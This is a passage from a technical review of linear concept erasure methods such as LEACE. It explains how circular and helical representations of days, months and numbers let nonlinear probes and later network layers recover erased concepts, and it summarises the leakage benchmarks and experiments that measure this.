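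The result also depends on which day comes first. If the count starts on Sunday, the fold runs through Wednesday and merges Saturday with Sunday. Both weekend days are at 0.90 and no working day is above 0.22, so a single threshold always identifies the weekend. If the count starts on Monday, the best possible guess about whether a day falls on the weekend is no better than always answering "working day".

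Curves that don't close can fold in the same way. Let z run from −1 to 1 over the years 1900 to 1999, and let the representation be the parabola (z, z²). The second coordinate has zero covariance with z, so erasing the year as a number deletes the first coordinate and leaves the second. The second coordinate still gives a year's distance from the middle of the century, but not whether the year falls before or after it. The hundred years collapse into 50 pairs, so erasure removes exactly one of the representation's 6.64 bits of information about the year and leaves 5.64.

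A trained network can divide its number representations in a similar way. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a small attention model to report the largest number so far in a sequence of numbers from 1 to 1,000. The model's number embeddings formed a curve. One direction accounted for 70% of their variance, and an embedding's position along that direction rose almost steadily with the number.

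The researchers replaced this component in a smaller number's embedding with the one from a larger number. At 40% of the relevant positions, the model then kept treating the smaller number as the maximum after a larger one had appeared. The swap changed which number the model reported at under 1% of positions. Swapping everything except that component changed the reported number at 92% of positions and the ordering at under 3%. An eraser that uses the number as its label would probably delete something close to the ordering direction, and the model could still identify the numbers. This is a minimal model, and Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that the same division is common in deep networks.

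### Labels that leave the circle untouched

LEACE can also leave a circle exactly as it was. Put spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), and let the label separate the mild seasons, spring and autumn, from the extreme ones, summer and winter. Opposite points share a label, so both class means are at the centre. The cross-covariance is zero and LEACE changes nothing. Yet x² − y² is 1 for the mild seasons and −1 for the extreme ones. (This is the earlier example of four red and blue clusters, turned by 45°.)

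Any label on evenly spaced points around a circle is a sum of waves that complete one cycle per turn, two cycles per turn, and so on. The circle's coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, complete one cycle per turn. Waves of different frequencies have zero covariance, so LEACE depends only on the part of the label that completes one cycle per turn. The weekend label has such a part, but the label for mild and extreme seasons, cos 2θ, does not.

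This failure cannot occur with seven evenly spaced days. Because 7 is prime, the only group of days that averages to the centre is all seven, so LEACE deletes exactly one direction for any yes/no label. The failure can occur with twelve months, because March, June, September and December form a square around the centre. Erasing "last month of a quarter" from a flat circle of months therefore removes nothing.

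In a finite sample, the class means nearly always differ slightly by chance, and LEACE then deletes a whole direction however small the difference is. For the four seasons, the outcome depends on which direction is deleted. If it is the x-axis, the mild seasons end up at 0 and the extreme ones at 1 and −1, which a nonlinear probe can still separate. If it is the diagonal (1, 1), spring and winter end up at the same point, as do summer and autumn, so no probe can tell mild seasons from extreme ones. In a representation with thousands of dimensions, the deleted direction would usually point mostly outside the circle's plane, leaving the circle almost intact.

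### Curves with several frequencies

The calculations so far use flat circles, but the averages for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B span six dimensions. A more realistic representation has several frequencies:

x(θ) = (a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …, a_m cos mθ, a_m sin mθ)

Here a_n is the radius of the circle with frequency n. A single number, θ, still gives the position on the curve, so the curve has intrinsic dimension one, although its linear span can have 2m dimensions.

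Someone who knows a concept is circular might naturally use cos θ and sin θ as the labels to erase. Engels and colleagues used them as the targets of the probe that found the weekday circle. With these labels, Σ_XZ has rank 2, and LEACE deletes only the circle with frequency 1.

After that erasure, a linear probe can still separate any day of the week from the rest, because the second circle contains all seven days, equally spaced, in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. Months are a little harder to separate. The second circle puts January and July at the same point, and the third puts January, May and September at the same point, but a month's positions on the two circles together still identify it.

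The higher frequencies need not be faint, either. Karkada and colleagues derive their sizes for word embeddings, assuming that how often two words appear together falls off exponentially with their distance around the cycle. With many evenly spaced words, a_n is proportional to

1 / √(1 + (πsn)²)

where s measures how slowly the co-occurrence falls off. Whatever the value of s, the second circle has at least half the radius of the first, and the third has at least a third. If a concept has three frequencies, deleting the first leaves more than a quarter of the variance.

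Coding the days as seven categories avoids this problem, because LEACE then removes every direction in which the seven averages differ. It deletes six dimensions instead of two, and for twelve months with all their frequencies it deletes eleven. The idealised number helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark spans eight dimensions, so equalising the averages of all 100 numbers means deleting all eight.

Erasing a concept that lies on a surface can require removing more dimensions than erasing one on a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* explains a spherical arrangement of stars and other celestial objects in language models with spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. Although a point on a sphere needs only two coordinates, the harmonics from degree 1 to L span (L + 1)² − 1 dimensions, which is 3 for a plain sphere (L = 1), 8 for L = 2 and 15 for L = 3.

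Other concepts may use the dimensions that erasure removes. When Llama-3.1-8B adds up months at the last token of a question, it holds the sum in number features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for these features on ordinary addition prompts, then used the same probes to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. Deleting the number features to erase the month there would therefore damage ordinary addition too. The full extent of the damage is unclear, because the model may spread the information over more than eight dimensions. For months and weekdays, the researchers searched subspaces of up to eight dimensions, and the largest usually worked best.

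### Parity on the number helix

The number helix is a more misleading case because a linear probe works perfectly before erasure and fails afterwards, but its failure doesn't show what information remains. Suppose a researcher wants to erase whether a number a from 0 to 99 is odd or even. Before erasure, a linear probe can read parity without error from the helix's period-2 coordinate, cos πa.

A theorem in *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows which features a linear eraser can affect here. It applies to N numbers grouped by their remainder after division by T, where T divides N exactly. The variance between the group averages equals the strength of the representation's waves at frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on, divided by N. For parity, T is 2 and the only such frequency is 1/2.

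Odd and even numbers have the same average on the circles with periods 5, 10 and 100. Their averages differ only in the period-2 coordinate and on the line that represents a number's size, where the even numbers average 49 and the odd ones 50. LEACE deletes one direction, which combines the period-2 coordinate with a little of the line, and leaves the three circles unchanged.

But parity remains fully recoverable after erasure removes one dimension and the linear probe drops to chance, because the circle with period 10 still gives the last digit. Even and odd digits alternate around this circle, so a nonlinear probe can learn the pattern. A linear ten-way classifier can also predict the last digit, which determines parity.

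Erasing the last digit itself removes much more. Because the last digit has ten categories, LEACE deletes the line and the features with periods 2, 5 and 10, six dimensions in total, and leaves only the circle with period 100. In principle that circle still identifies every number and therefore every last digit, but neighbouring numbers are 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the circle with period 10. A modest amount of noise would hide the last digit, while the number's rough size would still be recoverable.

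### Spread and noise

Real representations scatter around their averages, and the scatter can either reveal an erased concept or hide it.

Scatter within each class can reveal the concept after erasure if its size differs between classes in directions where the class averages agree. For example, the flat circle of days could have a third coordinate with mean 0 for every day but a standard deviation of 1 on working days and 3 at the weekend, perhaps because people write about weekends in more varied contexts. Erasing all seven categories removes the circle's plane but leaves the third coordinate unchanged. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the best rule is to answer "weekend" whenever this coordinate is more than about 2.1 from zero. This rule is right 83% of the time, compared with 71% for always answering "working day".

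Scatter of the same size for every class blurs whatever the eraser left behind. Gupta and colleagues measured a typical scatter within each day of 0.65 times the ring's radius in natural text, or about 0.46 along any one axis if it is the same in all directions. After the weekend erasure, the weekend days are at ±0.43 on the circle's remaining coordinate. With bell-shaped scatter of the measured size, no predictor can get more than 71% right from that coordinate, so the leakage in accuracy is zero. Some information still survives. When the coordinate is exactly 0, the chance of a weekend is 43%, up from a base rate of 29%.

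Gupta and colleagues put all seven days into the same text, which let them remove the shift caused by the preceding text. This left 0.23 radii of scatter, and with that much scatter the best rule is right 86% of the time. An adversary with a single representation can't make this comparison, so it would have to infer the shift from the other dimensions, and how well that works is an open question.

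Neighbouring days on the real ring are also unevenly spaced, between 44° and 60° apart. This makes LEACE's projection slightly oblique, but the main results hold. Erasing the seven day labels still removes everything in the plane, and erasing the weekend label still leaves weekdays and weekend days with the same mean.

Another irregularity is that the weekday feature is closer to a cone than a circle, because the feature's strength sets the radius. After the weekend erasure, the remaining coordinate is the strength multiplied by a value from the table, so a band with fixed edges would often give the wrong answer. If the representation records the strength in a separate direction, as the cone shape suggests, an adversary could correct for this by dividing the coordinate by the strength.

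Noise also makes linear probes a poor guide to what an eraser has done. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same text. The LSTM's number embeddings had more total strength than the transformer's at the frequencies 1/10, 2/10 and so on up to 9/10, so the class means for the ten last digits were further apart. But a linear probe for the last digit did well on the transformer and was at chance on the LSTM, because the LSTM's embeddings scattered most in the directions that separated the digits. A linear probe can therefore be at chance even when the class means differ and nothing has been erased.

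### Experiments on cyclic concepts

No one appears to have published an experiment that runs LEACE on a cyclic concept in a language model and then tests the result with nonlinear probes, though two experiments come close.

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues take a model's representations of questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and use regression to remove the starting day and the number of days, both coded as categories. A clear circle for the answer day remains. According to EleutherAI's derivation, taking the residuals of such a regression is equivalent to Oracle LEACE, apart from a constant shift. The starting day can be worked out exactly from the circle and the number of days together, but not from the circle alone, because every answer is equally likely for every starting day over the full set of questions.

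The other experiment deletes frequencies one by one. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a small recurrent network to add two numbers modulo 113, so that the sum wraps around to 0 at 113. The network used six frequencies, and its output layer read them through 12 directions, two for each. Deleting any one frequency from this layer left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Deleting more of them in sequence gave these results:

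| Frequencies left | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 87.3% | 28.3% | 6.2% | 0.9% (chance) |

This fits the derivation for several frequencies, which predicts that an eraser that finds only one circle would barely affect the network. The low accuracy with one frequency left is probably due to noise. Since 113 is prime, any single frequency gives every number its own position, but neighbouring positions are only 3.2° apart. The correct answer then scores higher than the nearest wrong answers by only about 0.15% of the maximum score, while the last remaining circle deviates from a perfect circle by about 1.4%. Rangamani edited the weights of a frozen output layer and did not train a new adversary, so a probe trained for this purpose might recover more.

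### How the label decides the outcome

The table applies to noise-free points at equal distances. The rows with three frequencies assume that every frequency has a nonzero radius.

| Representation | Label given to LEACE | Dimensions removed | What survives | What can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days, flat circle | Seven categories | 2 | Nothing in the plane | Nothing |
| Seven days, flat circle | Weekend or not | 1 | All seven days | A band rule, or a linear seven-way classifier |
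| Seven days, flat circle | Day number, 0 to 6 | 1 | Three pairs of days and one single day | Any good classifier, but no regression that minimises squared error |
| Four seasons, flat circle | Mild or extreme | 0 | Everything | x² − y² |
| Twelve months, flat circle | Last month of a quarter or not | 0 | Everything | A nonlinear probe, or a linear twelve-way classifier |
| Seven days, three frequencies | cos θ and sin θ | 2 | All seven days, on two more circles | A linear probe |
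| Seven days, three frequencies | Seven categories | 6 | Only differences in spread outside the six dimensions | A nonlinear probe, if the spread differs between days |
| Numbers 0 to 99, helix | Odd or even | 1 | Parity, through the last digit | A nonlinear probe, or a linear ten-way classifier |
| Numbers 0 to 99, helix | Last digit, ten categories | 6 | A circle of 100 closely packed positions | A nonlinear probe, if there is very little noise |

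## How much nonlinear probes recover after linear erasure

Several groups have tested linear erasure on binary concepts such as gender and found that a nonlinear probe can usually still recover the concept, often with high accuracy. Comparable experiments on cyclic concepts are missing.

### The recovery test

Most of these measurements use a procedure that Elazar and Goldberg applied to text classifiers in 2018:

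1. Split the labelled examples into training, validation and test sets.
2. Fit the eraser on the training set and apply it to all three.
3. Train a new nonlinear probe on the edited training vectors, using the validation set to decide when to stop.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the edited test vectors and subtract the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

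The difference is the leakage. If the majority baseline is 54% and the probe gets 74% right, the leakage is 20 points.

The probe has to be trained after the edit, since one trained earlier might fail only because the vectors have moved. It has to be tested on unseen examples because a neural network can memorise the labels of its training examples.

### Gender in word vectors

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) was an early demonstration that gender information can survive debiasing in word vectors. It examined vectors that other researchers had debiased, including some from which Bolukbasi's method had deleted the gender direction. Words with the same gender stereotype still clustered together. For example, "nurse" was still close to "receptionist". A nonlinear classifier trained on some of the words could also predict whether others had leaned male or female before debiasing.

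Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tested this more systematically with kernel classifiers. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two points, and with a suitable kernel a classifier can draw curved boundaries. They took word vectors labelled as male- or female-biased and erased gender with a linear method that removes one dimension. A kernel classifier could still identify gender with over 99% accuracy, about the same as before the erasure.

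Their fuller comparison gives slightly lower averages. After linear erasure, a linear classifier scored 54%. Polynomial, Gaussian and Laplace kernels scored 98%, 96% and 93%, and a neural network with one hidden layer scored 97%. However, the test vectors came from a second neural network trained to imitate the erasure, which may have left traces of its own.

INLP had done somewhat better on the same word list, where a small neural network scored 85%.

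### Thirteen language models

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar published a much broader benchmark in *MANCE* (July 2026), alongside a nonlinear eraser of the same name. They took middle-layer representations from 13 open language models in the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, ranging from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three concepts from each: the gender of the person in a biography, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the safety of chatbot responses. This makes 39 settings, each with 7,200 training, 2,400 validation and 2,400 test examples. The probe was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, trained for at most 200 steps.

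LEACE left about 18 to 19 points of leakage on average, and INLP about 14 to 16. The ranges come from two tables, one of which ignores the sign of the leakage when averaging. The other keeps the sign, so a probe that scores 2 points below the baseline counts as −2 instead of 2 and offsets a probe that scores above it. Across all 39 settings, LEACE averages 19.0 without signs and 18.6 with them, while INLP averages 16.0 and 13.6. The sign can't explain LEACE's 0.4-point gap, because its probes scored at or above the baseline on these settings. Perhaps the two tables come from separate training runs.

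The averages also depend on how far the researchers let accuracy fall on a related control task, such as predicting profession when the erased concept was gender. They set limits of 1, 3, 5 and 10 points. LEACE makes a single edit, which stayed within the 1-point limit in 38 of the 39 settings. For INLP, they reported the round with the least leakage among those within the limit. They appear to have chosen that round on the test data, so INLP's figures probably understate its leakage slightly.

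The results differ by concept. The last column of the table shows the results after a second linear step, CovMatch, which deletes the two directions along which the two classes differ most in spread.

| Concept | Majority baseline | Leakage after LEACE | Leakage after LEACE and CovMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 20.4 | 14.8 |
| Safety | 51.0% | 22.2 | 11.5 |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 13.3 | 0.3 |

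Avitan and colleagues conclude that linear methods already solve sycophancy. This holds for LEACE with CovMatch, and for INLP in most models, where it left a point or less. LEACE alone did not solve it in every model. It left nothing in four models, but 30 points in Llama 3.2 1B, 34 in Llama 3.2 3B and 37 in Mistral 7B. INLP left 0.3 points in each of those three.

INLP was much less effective on the other two concepts, gender and safety, where it left between 13 and 34 points in the Qwen, Llama and Mistral models.

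### Forty facial attributes

The same benchmark erased 40 attributes from CLIP's representations of CelebA photographs. Average leakage was much lower, at 6.4 points for LEACE and 5.5 for INLP. LEACE brought 16 attributes to within half a point of the baseline, and INLP brought 26.

Leakage varied widely around these averages. After LEACE, it was 40 points for wearing lipstick, 37 for being male and 30 for smiling. It was zero for baldness, but this is weak evidence of erasure. Few people in the photographs are bald, so even a perfect probe would be only a few points more accurate than always answering "not bald".

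The image experiments were also small, with 1,200 training and 300 test photographs per attribute. For an attribute that half the people have, the standard error of the probe's accuracy is nearly 3 points. On "pointy nose", the probe scored 5 points below the baseline, which lowers the signed average. AUROC doesn't shrink when an attribute is rare, so the values of 0.86 to 0.90 that He and colleagues found on CelebA are probably a better guide to how much information remained.

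### A harder test

In October 2026, Pont and Garth used a more thorough probe in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*. They tried one, two and three hidden layers, searched over learning rates, trained for up to 200 passes through the data, and kept the version that did best on validation data.

Their four datasets each have a task and an unwanted concept:

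- Photographs of birds, where the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds and the concept is whether the background is land or water.
- Biographies of surgeons and nurses, where the task is profession and the concept is gender.
- Tweets, where the task is whether the tweet mentioned another user and the concept is whether its dialect is African-American or Standard American English.
- Online comments, where the task is toxicity and the concept is whether the comment refers to gender or sexual orientation.

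They report leakage as twice the balanced accuracy, minus one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 50% however common each class is. The table gives their results as balanced accuracy. The last column shows results for linear probes they trained separately within each task class, for example on surgeons alone and nurses alone.

| Concept | Nonlinear probe, unedited | Nonlinear probe, after INLP | Nonlinear probe, after LEACE | Linear probes within task classes, after LEACE |
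|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 89.9% | 85.5% | 87.3% | 86.2% |
| Gender | 99.4% | 96.8% | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| Dialect | 78.0% | 76.5% | 77.6% | 69.1% |
| Gender or orientation mentioned | 71.4% | 65.7% | 68.0% | 66.7% |

A linear probe's balanced accuracy was below 55% after each of these erasures. The nonlinear probe's fell by at most 3.4 points after LEACE and 5.7 points after INLP.

In the benchmark by Avitan and colleagues, the probe's accuracy on gender after LEACE averaged 74%, well below the 99% that Pont and Garth found. Pont and Garth's stronger probe may explain some of the difference, but they also used a different model (BERT) and only two professions, which had a particularly strong link to gender.

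### What causes the leak

Leakage could come from curved representations, classes that differ in spread, a correlation between the concept and something the eraser preserves, or an eraser that removes too few dimensions. These explanations overlap, and some have better evidence than others.

**Unequal spread.** After LEACE, the two classes have the same mean but can have different covariance matrices, Σ₊ and Σ₋. CovMatch calculates the difference,

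ΔΣ = Σ₊ − Σ₋

and deletes the two eigenvectors of ΔΣ with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign. Deleting two random directions from a representation with between 896 and 5,376 dimensions would hardly affect a probe, but deleting these two cut the average leakage on the text settings from 18.6 to 8.9 points. That removed nearly all of the leakage for sycophancy, about half for safety and about a quarter for gender. On the photographs, leakage fell only from 6.4 to 5.1.

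So differences in covariance carry much of the leaked information about text. Avitan and colleagues found that deleting more than two directions didn't reduce leakage further. The rest must depend on subtler differences between the classes, or on differences in covariance too small to estimate from about 7,000 examples.

However, differences in covariance can come from a curve as well as from two clouds of different sizes. On the circle of four seasons, LEACE can't separate the mild seasons from the extreme ones because both pairs are centred on the origin. The mild seasons vary only along the x-axis and the extreme ones only along the y-axis, so CovMatch would delete both axes and remove the circle. On the weekday circle after the weekend erasure, the remaining coordinate has a variance of 0.19 for weekend days and 0.62 for working days, so CovMatch would delete it too. The fall in leakage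 is therefore compatible with either curvature or unequal spread.

CovMatch would also leave some curved representations intact. On the circle of last digits, the even digits form a regular pentagon and the odd digits form another. The two pentagons have the same mean and covariance matrix, so neither LEACE nor CovMatch would remove anything from this circle when erasing whether a digit is even or odd.

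**Correlated concepts.** As the covariance formula showed, an eraser that keeps the linear task signal leaves, within at least one task class, a linear trace of any concept correlated with the task. In the experiments by Pont and Garth, the task and concept labels agreed in 88% to 95% of the training examples, so this effect should be strong. The last column of their table fits this prediction. Linear probes within each task class did almost as well as the nonlinear probe on three of the four datasets, but rather worse on dialect.

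A nonlinear probe can exploit this without the task label by estimating the task class from the representation and then applying the linear rule that works for that class.

Correlation may also explain why CovMatch helped least with gender, which is strongly correlated with profession. In the earlier example, LEACE leaves t − 0.6c, a mixture of a task feature and a correlated concept feature. Both concept classes then have mean 0 and variance 0.64, so there would be no difference for CovMatch to remove, but a threshold at 0 still identifies the class 80% of the time.

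Pont and Garth varied the strength of the correlation, but they reported its effect on task accuracy, not on nonlinear leakage. No experiment here shows how much leakage would remain if the task and the concept were independent.

LEACE removes one dimension for a yes/no concept, which may be too few to stop a nonlinear probe. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) tested a linear edit that removes hundreds. They trained an orthogonal projection to match the whole distributions of the two classes, not just their means. On BERT's 768-dimensional representations of biographies, keeping 50 dimensions lowered a neural network's accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 54.1% (chance was 53.5%), but accuracy on profession also fell, from 80.0% to 54.1%. Keeping 150 dimensions gave 55.9% on gender and 65.5% on profession.

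A linear edit can therefore stop this nonlinear probe almost completely, but with a serious drawback. The result seems to depend mainly on how many dimensions the edit removes. When Pont and Garth ran the same method on surgeons and nurses, the nonlinear probe still had a balanced accuracy of 99.0%. They had tuned each eraser for task accuracy while limiting only linear leakage, which probably favoured versions that removed few dimensions.

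This explanation is compatible with the one based on curvature. If a curve's linear span has six dimensions and LEACE removes one of them, nonlinear probes can still recover information about the concept because of both the curve's shape and the number of dimensions removed.

None of these studies isolates curvature. *MANCE* comes closest to direct evidence, with a small comparison in its appendix. For each example, Avitan and colleagues estimated the direction in which the concept changes among nearby points and measured its angle to a single direction fitted to the whole dataset. If the concept lay along one straight line, the angles would be close to zero. The angles averaged 77° to 83° for sycophancy and 52° to 56° for gender, depending on the layer.

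Avitan and colleagues say that these angles do not directly estimate curvature. Noise in the local directions would also produce large angles, since two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular. Sycophancy was also the easiest concept to erase with linear methods, though one might expect it to be harder to erase if the angles measured curvature.

To isolate the effect of curvature, researchers would need to compare representations that curve by different amounts but have the same class means, covariances and correlations with other concepts. They could do this with synthetic data. In a language model, they could erase several labels from one cyclic concept, such as weekend versus weekday and day of the week, and check whether nonlinear probes recover as much as expected from a circular representation.

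### Why a failed probe does not prove removal

If a nonlinear probe beats the baseline on unseen examples by more than chance would explain, the representation still encodes the concept. A failure to beat the baseline is inconclusive, because the concept may be gone or the probe may have missed it.

After linear erasure of Ravfogel and colleagues' word vectors, some nonlinear probes missed the concept while others recovered it. A classifier with a sigmoid kernel scored 49%, about the same as guessing, while a neural network scored 97% on the same vectors. A classifier that weighted all the kernels equally also scored 49%, even though one of them, the polynomial kernel, scored 98% alone.

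In another of Avitan and colleagues' results, LEACE reduced a probe's accuracy on gender in Gemma 3 12B to exactly the majority baseline of 53.9%, which suggests that the probe gave the same answer for every biography. They then applied CovMatch to the LEACE output, and a new probe scored 60.6%. CovMatch only deletes directions, so it can't add information about gender, and the 6.7-point rise is far too large to be sampling error with 2,400 test examples. The first probe must have missed information that was there. This was one of only five text settings, out of 39, in which LEACE reached the baseline.

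A probe can fail for several reasons:

- **It can't express the right rule.** Take parity on the circle of last digits. If the digit's angle is θ, then cos 5θ is 1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones. Written in terms of the circle's two coordinates, this is a polynomial of degree 5. All products of up to four coordinates have the same average for even and odd digits, so by the equal-means theorem no weighted sum of them can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. A probe limited to squares and products of two coordinates would find nothing, while one with fifth powers could be perfect.
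- **It has too little data.** A 768-dimensional representation has about 295,000 squares and pairwise products. With 1,200 training photographs, a probe may not be able to tell which of them carry the concept.
- **Training stops too soon.** After LEACE, the training data contains no linear signal to get the probe started, so its accuracy may improve slowly at first. A rule that ends training after a few checks without improvement can then stop a probe that would have succeeded later. This may be what happened with Gemma 3 12B.

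Researchers can reduce these risks by training several probes and reporting the highest accuracy that any of them reaches. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025) do this with several kinds of nonlinear adversary in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. The highest accuracy is a sounder measure than the accuracy of one fixed network, but it is still only a lower bound on what a better adversary could recover.

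Accuracy also doesn't measure how difficult it is for a probe to extract the concept, so Saillenfest and Lemberger report description length as well, which is higher when a probe needs more effort to reach its accuracy. The two measures can rank erasers differently. On the biographies, a probe reached 54.1% accuracy with a description length of 193.5 kilobits after their projection to 50 dimensions, compared with 58.8% and 236.9 kilobits after FaRM, an earlier nonlinear eraser. Their projection therefore hid gender better than FaRM by accuracy but worse by description length.

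## How later layers of a network rebuild an erased concept

In the experiments on word vectors, biographies and photographs, researchers trained a separate probe after the edit. When an engineer edits a vector in the middle of a network, the later layers already act as a nonlinear probe. After an edit to the output of layer 5 in a twelve-layer transformer, seven more attention modules and seven more MLPs process the result, and a guarantee about linear probes doesn't cover what they compute.

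Later layers are less able to recover an erased concept than a new probe is, because they were not trained on edited vectors. They can still make the concept linearly readable again, by recomputation or by copying. In recomputation, a later layer computes the concept from whatever information the eraser left in the same vector. In copying, attention brings the concept in from a place the edit did not reach. A better eraser would prevent recomputation but not copying.

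### Recomputation in a ReLU layer

ReLU, the activation function in the original transformer's MLP, sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. On the circle of four seasons, the horizontal coordinate x has the same mean for mild and extreme seasons. Two neurons can each take x as input, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1.

| Season | Class | x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Sum |
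|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | mild | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | extreme | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autumn | mild | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Winter | extreme | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two neurons' outputs sum to |x|, which separates the classes perfectly. The MLP's output weights can write this sum to the residual stream, where a linear probe will find it. The same two neurons would partly restore the distinction between the weekend and working days on the weekday circle, because the coordinate that LEACE leaves there has an average absolute value of 0.43 for the weekend and 0.70 for working days.

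Even a single ReLU neuron can make an erased concept linearly detectable again. Since ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, its average over a class is half the class mean plus half the average of |x|. If x is normally distributed with mean 0 in both classes, but its standard deviation is 1 in one and 3 in the other, the neuron averages 0.40 in the first class and 1.20 in the second. This requires no special training, only some weight on x, although the neuron's other inputs will add noise.

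Absolute values don't always help. In the earlier example where class A is usually +1 and occasionally −9, and class B is the mirror image, |x| averages 1.8 in both classes. But a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 5) always outputs 0 for class A and outputs 4 for a tenth of class B. More generally, the averages of ReLU(w·x − c) over a class, for all weights w and thresholds c, determine the whole distribution of that class. So unless the edited representation is independent of the concept, there is some possible ReLU neuron whose average differs between classes. Whether a particular network contains a neuron close enough to that one is an empirical question. (Many current models use smoother functions such as SiLU. The pair of neurons then outputs x·tanh(x/2), which also grows as x moves away from zero in either direction.)

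A ReLU layer before the edit can also prepare a nonlinear copy of the concept. Let a be some other feature and b the concept, each +1 or −1 and independent of each other. A neuron that receives their sum outputs

ReLU(a + b) = ½(1 + a + b + ab)

If the layer has enough neurons to represent a, b and their product p = ab separately, a linear eraser deletes b but leaves p, because p has zero covariance with b. The next ReLU layer can then calculate b from a and p, since |a + p| − 1 = ap = b. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for features of any size, in which the product becomes ab / max(|a|, |b|).

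They also saw a concept return in a real network, the vision transformer DINOv2. They applied LEACE at layer 9 to erase whether a bird photograph had a land or water background. At that layer, the direction that had originally detected the background had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe had 0.59, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Both linear detectors recovered within two layers. The class means at layer 9 were equal, but the covariance matrices still had different orientations, which is the kind of difference that a nonlinear layer can make linearly detectable again.

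The network was still training during this experiment, on images where the background always matched the type of bird, so training rewarded any use of the background that got past the eraser. *LEACE* left open whether training would get around an eraser by encoding the concept nonlinearly, and here the background did survive in nonlinear form. A frozen network might recover less. The two layers also contain attention modules, which could have copied some of the background information instead of rebuilding it.

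### Copying through attention

Suppose a researcher erases the day from the last token of "Two days from Monday is" at layer 10. The vector for "Monday" still contains the day, and an attention module in layer 11 can copy it to the last token. This copying can happen even if the edit made the last token's vector fully independent of the day.

An edit can also leave the concept in the same token's residual stream. In many transformers, each block takes a normalised copy of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream itself. If the eraser edits only that copy, the next block's copy comes from a stream that still contains the concept.

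*Amnesic Probing* measured how much of an erased concept returns in later layers. It used INLP to remove coarse part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, then trained new probes on all the later layers. After edits to any of the first seven layers, the later probes were only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points less accurate than without the edit. After edits to the remaining layers, the loss was between 16.57 and 46.39 points.

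Copying was possible here because the researchers did not edit BERT's special tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a sentence. A second version of the experiment, in which the word was hidden and BERT had to infer its part of speech from context, suggests that recomputation mattered more. After an edit to the second layer, probes on later layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy. When the word is visible, its edited vector probably still identifies it, and later layers can recompute that "dog" is a noun. The paper warns against comparing the two versions directly, since the edits removed different numbers of dimensions.

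### A galaxy's size returns within one attention module

In the astronomy model that Zhang and colleagues studied, linear probes could read an erased concept almost as well as in the unedited model after just one more attention module. The model, AION-1, is a transformer with 12 blocks that processes images of galaxies along with measurements of their brightness. The researchers erased all linear trace of how spread out a galaxy looks from the output of block 1, then trained new linear probes at every later stage. Immediately after the attention module in block 2, a probe explained 90.9% of the variance in this property, compared with 91.2% in the unedited model. At the end of the encoder, a probe explained 91.3%, compared with 93.6%.

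The concept returned before the MLP in block 2 had run, so the evidence favours attention over recomputation in an MLP. The researchers had applied the eraser to all 585 tokens, so attention did not copy the concept from unedited ones. The likely gap is that they fitted the eraser to the average of each galaxy's token vectors, so its guarantee covers that average but not individual tokens.

For example, let s be a galaxy's spread, and suppose that in some coordinate the half of the tokens near the centre of the image hold the value s and the half near the edge hold −s. The average is 0 for every galaxy, so the eraser doesn't need to change that coordinate. An attention module takes a weighted sum over tokens, so a module that gives more weight to the central tokens outputs a multiple of s, which a linear probe can read. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Attention weights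 are a nonlinear function of the tokens, so a nonlinear calculation inside the module may also have contributed. The researchers leave open whether the encoder recomputed the erased representation or formed a different one.

The rebuilt information about spread was almost as readable as the original, but it didn't fully replace the original in the model's task of predicting redshift. Redshift is the stretching of a galaxy's light, which astronomers use to estimate distance. A linear probe for redshift at the end of AION-1's encoder explained 91.8% of the variance without the edit and 86.5% with it. An eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered the figure only to 90.8%.

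### Concept scrubbing

If later layers can restore a concept, an obvious response is to erase it at every layer. *LEACE* calls this concept scrubbing. INLP is unsuitable for the job, because it removes so many dimensions that repeating it across layers reduces a language model's output to gibberish. Scrubbing with LEACE works as follows:

1. Run the training text through the embedding layer and fit an eraser on the input to the first block.
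2. Apply that eraser to the data, then run the first block on the edited vectors.
3. Fit a new eraser on the resulting input to the second block, apply it, and continue to the last block.

The order in which the erasers are fitted matters because every edit changes the vectors that later blocks produce. If an engineer fitted all the erasers on the unedited model and then switched them on together, the later ones would have the wrong means and covariances and could leave a linear trace. Fitting each eraser with the earlier ones switched on avoids this. If block 1 turns a nonlinear remnant of the concept into a linear one, the eraser for block 2 is fitted on data that contain the linear remnant and will delete it.

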